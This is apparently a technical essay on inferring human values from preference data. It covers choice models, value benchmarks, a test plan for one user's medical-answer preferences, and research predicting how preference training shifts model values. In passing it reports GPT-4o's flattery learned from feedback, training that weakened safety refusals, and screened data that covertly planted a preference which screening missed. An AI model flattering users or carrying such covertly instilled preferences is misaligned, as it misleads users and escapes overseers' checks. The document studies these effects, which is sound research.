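The Bradley–Terry model belongs to a family of models that also assume independence from other options, meaning that adding a third answer should not change the ratio between the chances of choosing the first two. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) gives an example in which people guess someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, each gets 50%. When "feline" is added with the same score, the model predicts a third for each. In reality, the people who would have guessed "cat" would split between "cat" and "feline", and "dog" would keep its 50%.

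Offering several similar answers can reverse an inferred preference, because they split the choices of the people who like them. Suppose 70% of annotators like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, and each annotator picks the best of four answers, three detailed and one short. If the detailed answers are interchangeable, each gets about 23% of the choices and the short one gets 30%. A model that assumes independence then scores the short answer 0.25 points higher than any detailed one, and an investigator would report that people value brevity. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in an experiment that offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and three longer ones from GPT-4. They add that the problem is much less pronounced when people compare only two answers at a time.

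Similarity can still distort comparisons of two answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the same assumption on Chatbot Arena votes and links its failures to how similar the models' answers are. Suppose two answers about ibuprofen are identical except that one adds a pharmacist's phone number. Almost everyone would choose the one with the number, so the Bradley–Terry model would give it a much higher score. The model would then wrongly predict that adding the number greatly improves an answer's chances against every other answer too.

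An investigator could check this by offering the woman her usual short, cautious answer, a long, bold one, and a reworded copy of the long one. She chooses the short answer 90% of the time when only the first two are offered. Adding the copy should lower this to 9/11, or 82%, if independence holds, but leave it at 90% if she treats the long answers as the same. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 140 choices with two options and 140 with three, so the test needs a group of users. The investigator would also have to look at individuals, because pooled choices can violate independence even when each user's choices satisfy it.

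### Recovering planted values

Researchers don't know in advance what real people value, so they also test their methods on simulated choices based on preferences they set themselves. Findeis and colleagues did this with preferences for cats and lemon ice cream. Chawla and colleagues found that their mixture model recovered up to four planted rankings well but did worse with five.

The simulated data should resemble the real data in size and flaws. A method that recovers caution from 10,000 varied comparisons may fail on 20 in which the more cautious response is always the shorter one. It also helps to simulate users who click at random, since their choices can easily appear to favour something. A method that confidently reports values for these users has failed, however well it recovers the values planted in other simulated users. Passing these tests shows only that the method works if people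 choose in the way the simulation assumes.

### When confounded features come apart

High accuracy on held-out choices is poor evidence that a predictor has learned what people value if those choices contain the same confounds as the original ones. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines human preferences between descriptions of people's emotions written by language models. A predictor could do well by learning which models' style people usually preferred. The researchers looked separately at pairs where people chose against this pattern, which a predictor that knows only style always gets wrong. After removing the influence of style, they found almost no signal about which description was better.

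Selecting pairs by how people chose also puts careless clicks in the group that goes against the pattern, and a predictor that had correctly learned what people value would lose points for each one. It's better to build pairs that separate features which usually occur together, and to decide which pairs to use before anyone chooses.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to test language models. It distinguishes deep values, which people want to hold on reflection, from shallow preferences, which they just happen to have. Six of its 11 deep values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and not harming others. The other five are social values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and universalism. The shallow preferences are for things like formal or informal address.

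1. A model reads several choices by a fictional user between two AI agents. In one example, the user always picks a legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates.
2. The model then sees a new choice with the updates swapped. One assistant avoids harm and gives few updates, while the other corrects errors and gives frequent ones.
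3. The model predicts which assistant the user would choose. The score is the share of predictions that follow the deeper value, so a model that always follows it scores 1 and one that always follows the shallow preference scores 0.

Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the values and shallow preferences in 400 ways across eight areas, including health care, finance and education. They took typical tasks for each area from a US government database of occupations. They used GPT-4o to generate the shallow preferences, and 13 people rated how neutral and widely applicable these preferences were.

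Three checks with human participants support the materials. In the first, 28 people rated whether pairs of options differed in deep values or shallow preferences. Excluding neutral ratings, 91% were correct for the deep values and the 20 shallow preferences in the final benchmark. In the second, 20 people learned which value a user put first and predicted the user's choice, and 91% of their predictions followed that value. In the third, 21 people matched descriptions of agents to the value and shallow preference each was meant to express, with 98% accuracy.

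Nine models answered about 105,000 questions in all. The mean score was 0.30, and scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall. Scores varied more by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time, universalism 42%, and fidelity and self-improvement least often.

### What a score of 0.30 measures

The examples can't show which reading is right, because the user would pick the first assistant every time whether she cares about avoiding harm or about frequent updates. By Bayes' rule, a model that reasons correctly should therefore consider each reading as likely after seeing the examples as before. The score measures which reading the model assumes by default. Consistent with this, the mean score was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 40.

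A low score is not an error rate, because the users are invented and there is no fact about whether they cared more about harm or updates. Someone who keeps choosing a legal assistant that sends frequent updates may well just like updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value, and they describe their results as a test of models' inductive biases, or default assumptions. People were not given the models' task in any of the human checks, so it isn't clear whether they would score higher than 0.30.

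An earlier study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), used the same design and described it as a measure of bias. It gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment, the deeper feature, over punctuation, so language models don't always follow the most superficial feature. Their defaults depend on the features, and the study found that strong defaults were hard to change with instructions.

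However, the default assumption may not be the whole explanation. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to follow the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences, the mean score rose only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their explanations often mentioned the surface features. If models had identified both features and guessed that the shallow one mattered, the instruction should have helped more. Models did well on the human checks, where the prompts named the values, so Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer which value explains a set of choices. But the instruction didn't specify which features counted as values, and a model could reasonably have treated frequent updates as a sign of valuing openness.

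All nine models came out by April 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But if caution and brevity are confounded in the woman's record, any model's answer about which one she values comes from the model's assumptions, even if the answer is right.

A better test would add evidence that separates the two readings and check whether the model updates its probabilities. Suppose the model initially assigns a 30% probability to the value and 70% to the shallow preference, and the user follows whichever she cares about in 88% of her choices. After one choice that favours the value over the preference, the probability of the value should rise to 76%, and after a second to 96%. If it stays at 30%, the model has failed to use the new evidence, and its default assumption doesn't explain that failure.

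A model can also look for such evidence itself. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that models can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking the user informative questions. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) found that training on ambiguous examples can make models better at working out which task is intended.

### New subjects and other signals

If the woman values caution, rather than just liking it in medical answers, it should also affect her other choices. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models extend users' preferences to new choices like this. GPT-4.1 created 100 fictional users, each with ten original preferences and three more that someone could reasonably infer from them. For example, a user who likes cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products might also want natural cleaning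 supplies. The models read conversations that revealed only the original preferences, then answered open-ended requests that called for the inferred ones.

All the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped. With the reminder, several models scored higher on the inferred preferences than they had on the original ones without it, though GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not. The lower scores are therefore at least partly due to models not applying what they know about a user, rather than being unable to make the inference.

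The study gives less evidence about whether such inferences are right. GPT-4.1 wrote both the original preferences and those that supposedly follow from them, and no real person confirmed the connection. For example, someone might buy cruelty-free cosmetics because a friend sells them, and still use bleach on the kitchen floor. Guo and colleagues also required the original preferences to be "value-free", so the benchmark mostly tests inferences from tastes. A test of value inference has to take the extended preference from the same person's real choices in the new subject.

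An inferred value that fails to predict choices in a new subject may still be correct, because another value may matter more there, as when the woman wants a bold answer about a film. But if she rejects caution about rewiring a lamp, "values caution" is too broad, and "is cautious about her health" may be accurate. If her comparisons suggest that she values caution but she never adds a warning when editing a draft, the choice model for one of these two signals is probably wrong, or she can't be bothered to edit.

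### Recognition and endorsement

By definition, a person endorses their values on reflection. Predicting their choices, however accurately, can't establish that endorsement, so an investigator has to ask them. Movva and colleagues took a step in this direction by matching the features they found with annotators' written explanations, but an annotator can mention a feature without endorsing it as a reason.

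People also misreport their reasons. The woman may dislike reading but say that she values caution, because that sounds more sensible. She may not know why she chose the short answers and come up with a plausible reason when asked. Or she may accept the system's inference because it is stated confidently. It helps to ask for her reason before showing her the inferred one, and to mix in statements from someone else's record.

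If a statement predicts a user's choices but she rejects it, it may describe a habit she would like to lose. If she endorses a statement that doesn't predict her choices, it may be an aspiration, or the test may not have included choices where it matters. In either case, the statement should not go into her profile as an established value.

### A test plan for the medical questions

Based on the woman's record, the combined effect of caution and brevity is about 2.2 points. If caution accounts for the whole effect, she should choose a long, cautious answer over a short, bold one 90% of the time. That figure should be 10% if brevity accounts for the whole effect and 50% if each accounts for half. The investigator should record these predictions before collecting any new choices.

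The plan needs 36 new comparisons, spread over several weeks, as well as six edits and a short conversation.

| Step | What she does | Pass for caution | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of pair | Compares 12 new pairs of short, cautious and long, bold answers | Picks the short, cautious one at least 9 times | The original pattern was luck or has changed |
| Separated features | Compares 12 pairs of long, cautious and short, bold medical answers | Picks the long, cautious one at least 10 times | Brevity, if she picks it twice or less; a mixture or no clear answer, if 3 to 9 times |
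| New subjects | Compares 12 similar pairs, six about mortgages and six about electrical repairs | Picks the long, cautious one at least 10 times | Her caution is limited to certain subjects |
| Another signal | Edits six bold drafts that lack a warning | Adds a warning or a referral at least 5 times | She doesn't care enough to edit, or the comparisons misled |
| Endorsement | Gives her reasons, then judges four statements, one taken from another user's record | Endorses caution and rejects the other user's statement | A habit, a false belief or a readiness to agree |

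The investigator should choose pairs on which a default model judge prefers the cautious answer half the time. Otherwise, the user's choices might match the judge's and show only that she has ordinary tastes. In six of the 12 separated medical pairs, the cautious answer should send her to a doctor or pharmacist. In the other six, it should give a direct warning, such as not to take the two tablets together. If she picks the cautious answer only when it sends her to a professional, she may think that a machine shouldn't give medical advice. If she keeps picking short, bold answers, the investigator can show her more pairs and tell her that a pharmacist has checked both answers in each. A switch to the long answers would suggest that she had been avoiding errors rather than length.

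The cut-offs allow for her inconsistency. Someone who follows caution 90% of the time passes the step with separated features in 89% of cases, while someone who weighs caution and brevity equally, or clicks at random, passes it in 2%. The investigator should confirm these rates by running the whole analysis on simulated users before involving her. The editing step is weaker, since someone who adds warnings half the time would pass it in 11% of cases. Even someone who follows caution 90% of the time throughout would fail at least one of the first four steps about a third of the time, so after a narrow miss the investigator should collect more choices of that kind rather than reject the value.

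The plan leaves out the log-odds test, which would take about 300 comparisons for one person. The investigator should report the Bradley–Terry model as an untested assumption and rely on which answer the person usually picks rather than on exact scores.

The final statement should be no broader than the results. Suppose she passes every step except the one on new subjects, where she picks the cautious answer in all six electrical pairs but only one of the six mortgage pairs. The investigator could then write that she values caution when someone might get hurt. If she passes the first four steps but rejects the statement, the accurate version is that she tends to choose cautious answers but doesn't want an assistant to assume she values caution.

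## Testing whether inferred values predict what a trained model does

If many users, like the woman with the medical questions, reward caution, a model trained on their feedback should become more cautious. This shift should be smaller if the comparisons that involve caution are removed from the training data. Her 20 choices are too few to change a model measurably, so this test is better suited to auditing a large dataset than to profiling one person.

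A correct prediction would show only that the feedback rewards caution in a form a model can learn. Users might not endorse what the model learned from their feedback, as with the flattery in GPT-4o.

### Why a failed prediction is ambiguous

If an investigator infers that users value caution, but the trained model is no more cautious than before, the inference may be wrong. But the model may also have learned brevity from the same comparisons, or the feedback may have favored caution too weakly to change the model's behavior.

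Preference data often seems to carry only a weak signal about values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration at many points during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, largely set these stances, and later training on standard preference data rarely changed them much. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually express nearly the same values.

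The training algorithm also matters. With one set of comparisons, the average probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 27 percentage points under SimPO (a variant of DPO), by 20 under PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) and by 1 under DPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe all three shifts as minimal, which is hard to accept for SimPO and PPO. A prediction that support would rise would have looked right or wrong depending on the algorithm.

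A model's starting point also affects what it does after training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. When asked for direct answers to questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. But when a model already leaned strongly towards one party, DPO on an even mixture left it close to where it started, and only a clear majority of opposing answers brought it back to the middle.

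### Training on one value and measuring the others

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) remove part of the ambiguity by building datasets around known values. They then measure how training on one value changes a model's behaviour on others. Their 66 values come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. One is to give substantive medical information instead of only referring the user to a clinician, which conflicts with the woman's apparent preference for referrals.

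They made the datasets in three steps.

1. They collected 334,610 comparisons from six public datasets, including HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Community Alignment.
2. For each value and comparison, a language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, judged which answer followed the value better, or whether neither did. A comparison counted as relevant if the probabilities that the judge gave the two answers differed by at least 0.5. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 would qualify, while 0.5 and 0.3 would not.
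3. Of the comparisons, 82% were relevant to at least one value. An algorithm assigned each to at most one value, favouring the strongest matches, until 49 values had 4,000 comparisons each. The other 17 had too few.

The judge decided which answer supported a value, regardless of which one the original annotators had preferred. The experiment therefore starts with values planted in the data and tests only the later step, from those values to the model's behaviour.

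Liu, Bhatia and colleagues first taught four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to follow instructions, using examples that involved none of the 66 values. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each of the 49 datasets. In a parallel experiment, they used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic conversations per value.

To measure the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and a language model scored how far each response followed each value. If a value's average score lies between 0 and 1, the effect of training is

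effect = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the score rises

effect = (after − before) / before, if the score falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, so the effect is 25%. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −25%.

Training on a value raised adherence to that value by 26% to 42% on average, depending on the model and method. It also changed adherence to other values. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the average effect was 33% on the trained value and 18%, up or down, on the others.

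To predict those side effects before training, the researchers turned each value into a list of numbers and assumed that training on one value would help similar values most. The simplest version used an embedding of the value's written description. The most accurate versions used the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One of them subtracted the average activations for responses that oppose a value from the average for responses that support it.

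| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with actual effects | How often it would order two effects correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 0.05 | 52% |
| Best activation-based method | 0.45 | 65% |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.89 | 86% |

The last column converts the correlations, assuming that predictions and effects follow a bell curve. The ceiling is below 1 because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while training on the first may help the second more than training on the second helps the first. The activation-based methods have some predictive power but miss most of the pattern that could be predicted. Basing the predictions on the actual training comparisons, instead of generic examples of each value, did not significantly improve them.

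The result for descriptions matters most for value inference because value inference often ends in a written principle. The wording of a principle such as "values caution" may be of little help in predicting what else will change when a model learns caution. However, the test compared sentence embeddings, and a person or a strong language model might learn more from the same descriptions.

A trial run predicts a trained model's behavior far better. The patterns of effects in any two of the four models trained with DPO had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.93, even when one model was about four times larger than the other. The correlation between DPO and supervised fine-tuning was only 0.58 to 0.69. Shared training data and scenarios probably account for some of the agreement. The study also relied on Qwen-3.6-27B to label the comparisons, write the scenarios and score the responses, so an odd interpretation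 of a value could affect every stage without being noticed.

### Predicting shifts from ordinary training data

Real datasets mix many values and often contain opposing examples. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Their test has 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. They used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the values at each stage of training. Values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO.

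They then tried to predict such changes using only the dataset and the model before training. For DPO, one method subtracts the activations for each rejected answer from those for the chosen one, averages the differences over the dataset, and measures how closely the average points in the direction of each value. This ranks the expected changes but doesn't estimate their sizes. Two other methods use text embeddings and gradients, which indicate how training would push the model.

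Predictions correlated positively with the actual changes for most models. Activations worked better for DPO, and embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. Training on a dataset of buggy code weakened some safety-related values. Activations predicted these changes moderately well, but embeddings could not predict them because the text looked like ordinary programming. Sun, Conmy and Engels nevertheless call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

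In the researchers' test, the answer that most favours a value is often a refusal, as when a model respects intellectual property by declining a request. A model that starts refusing more will therefore seem to gain many values at once, and a method that detects only the increase in refusals will put most of the values in roughly the right order. The researchers wrote a second test without refusals, but the changes still partly followed the same pattern. Some of the apparent success at predicting 265 values may come from predicting one broad tendency.

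Predictions can also fail because a comparison doesn't show what the model would have written itself. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. But training made the model less safe, because even the chosen answers were much less safe than its own. Similarly, if both answers in each of the woman's comparisons were bolder than the model's usual advice, training on her preference for the more cautious answer could make the model bolder.

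Opposing examples within a dataset also don't simply cancel out. Training on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made the model safer than training on all of it. When the researchers kept only the half that opposed a dataset's overall effect, the changes were smaller and harder to predict. They also reversed the labels on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO comparisons. The original labels pushed the model away from safety, against what it had learned in supervised fine-tuning. The reversed labels reinforced that earlier training and changed the model's values more.

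### Comparing the feedback with what the model absorbed

An earlier approach was to look inside the trained model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained three small models to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew the true feedback for each word. They then trained a probe, a simple predictor that takes a model's activations as input, to estimate the feedback the model had learned.

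The probes usually got the sign right but hardly recovered the order of the words. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.02 and 0.09. The probe for one model put "precious" at −0.81, though people had rated it at 2.7. The model may not have learned the finer distinctions, or the probe may have missed them. Errors were larger for words the trained model rarely wrote, which somewhat supports the first explanation.

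On a coarser task, probes distinguished rewarded from penalised kinds of text with at least 99.8% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests, because the two kinds differed in qualities such as toxicity, which a model may well represent before it is trained on feedback. Marks and colleagues didn't run the probes on the models before that training.

*The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models with DPO, each to prefer a different word, and used the other 49 words as controls. The preferred word rose on an internal measure that the researchers interpret as value, even in ordinary sentences. In ten more models trained to avoid a word, that word ranked lowest in 27.3% of cases, up from 21.9%. The models had absorbed the feedback, though the effect in the second test was modest.

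More recently, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted what a model would learn from preference data, then trained the model to check their predictions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, they used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference dataset used to train Olmo. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how groups of features changed after DPO, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. They correctly predicted that training on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals of unsafe requests, which fits the loss of safety that Sun, Conmy and Engels measured. These figures look much better than a correlation of 0.45, but the task was easier because many of the features concern style and the test prompts came from the same dataset.

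Reading the data can miss an effect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that people and language models had screened to remove any apparent connection to a target, such as Ronald Reagan. A keyword search and GPT-4o both predicted no effect. Wang and colleagues instead added the dataset's average activations to the model before this training and observed how its answers changed.

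| Target | Named as favourite before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The method got the direction right for the panda and Reagan, but it greatly underestimated the size of the Reagan effect, and it got New York wrong. The researchers also tried several strengths of the added activations and reported the best result, which makes the predictions look better than they would if the strength were fixed beforehand.

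### Training with and without the relevant examples

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 comparisons from many users and infers that they reward caution. The test could go as follows.

1. Write down the prediction, including its size, how to measure it and which other behaviours should stay the same. The starting model warns the user or suggests a professional in 40% of its answers to new medical questions. The investigator predicts at least 55% after training on all the feedback, and less than 45% without the relevant comparisons.
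2. Find the comparisons whose answers differ in caution, using a judge model and a fixed threshold, and check a sample by hand. Suppose there are 2,000.
3. Train three copies of the starting model: one on everything, one without the 2,000, and one without 2,000 comparisons picked at random. The third shows how much of any change comes from having less data. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
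4. Measure caution in medicine and in other subjects, then length, refusals, flattery and accuracy, in all the copies and in the starting model.

The table gives some possible results for caution.

| All feedback | Relevant comparisons removed | Random comparisons removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 58% | The feedback teaches caution, mostly through the relevant comparisons |
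| 60% | 58% | 59% | Other examples also teach caution, or the judge missed many |
| 60% | 44% | 45% | The model needed more data, and the removed comparisons were nothing special |
| 41% | 40% | 41% | The inference is wrong, or training didn't pick up the value |

With 500 test questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points between two copies, before counting differences between training runs.

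The case in the last row needs further testing. The investigator can train a copy of the model on only the 2,000 relevant comparisons. If that copy becomes more cautious, the comparisons do teach caution, but the other data outweighed them. If it doesn't, the next step is to check whether the chosen answers are any more cautious than the model's own. If the copy trained on all the data gives shorter answers, that would suggest it learned brevity instead.

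The first row doesn't settle that question either, because the 2,000 comparisons may favour short answers as well as cautious ones, so removing them removes both preferences. The investigator could train another copy of the model with the answers in those comparisons rewritten to equal length. If it becomes as cautious as the copy trained on everything, its caution doesn't depend on a preference for short answers.

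Filtering out comparisons can also fail when the inference about what they teach is right. Bhalla and colleagues removed comparisons that taught a model to write questionable fan fiction, but DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They suspect that related examples reinforced something the model had already learned in supervised fine-tuning. When they tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that models trained only on another model's answers to tasks such as maths problems picked up some of its political or religious leaning. If a cautious model wrote the answers in a dataset, a model trained on them could therefore become more cautious, even from comparisons unrelated to caution.

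Reversing labels, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals in LMArena votes, is a stronger intervention than removing them. But reversal also adds a signal in the opposite direction, so it can't show how much the original labels contributed.

It's worth scoring each behaviour in at least two ways. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared how readily several versions of a model agreed with users, and their ranking depended on whether the researchers scored the probability of agreement or the text the model wrote. To measure caution, the investigator could have a judge model rate the answers and also count explicit warnings and referrals.

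Training three copies of a large model, with several seeds each, may cost too much. Since side effects were similar across model sizes in the single-value experiments, an investigator can reasonably start with a smaller model, provided it is trained with the same algorithm.
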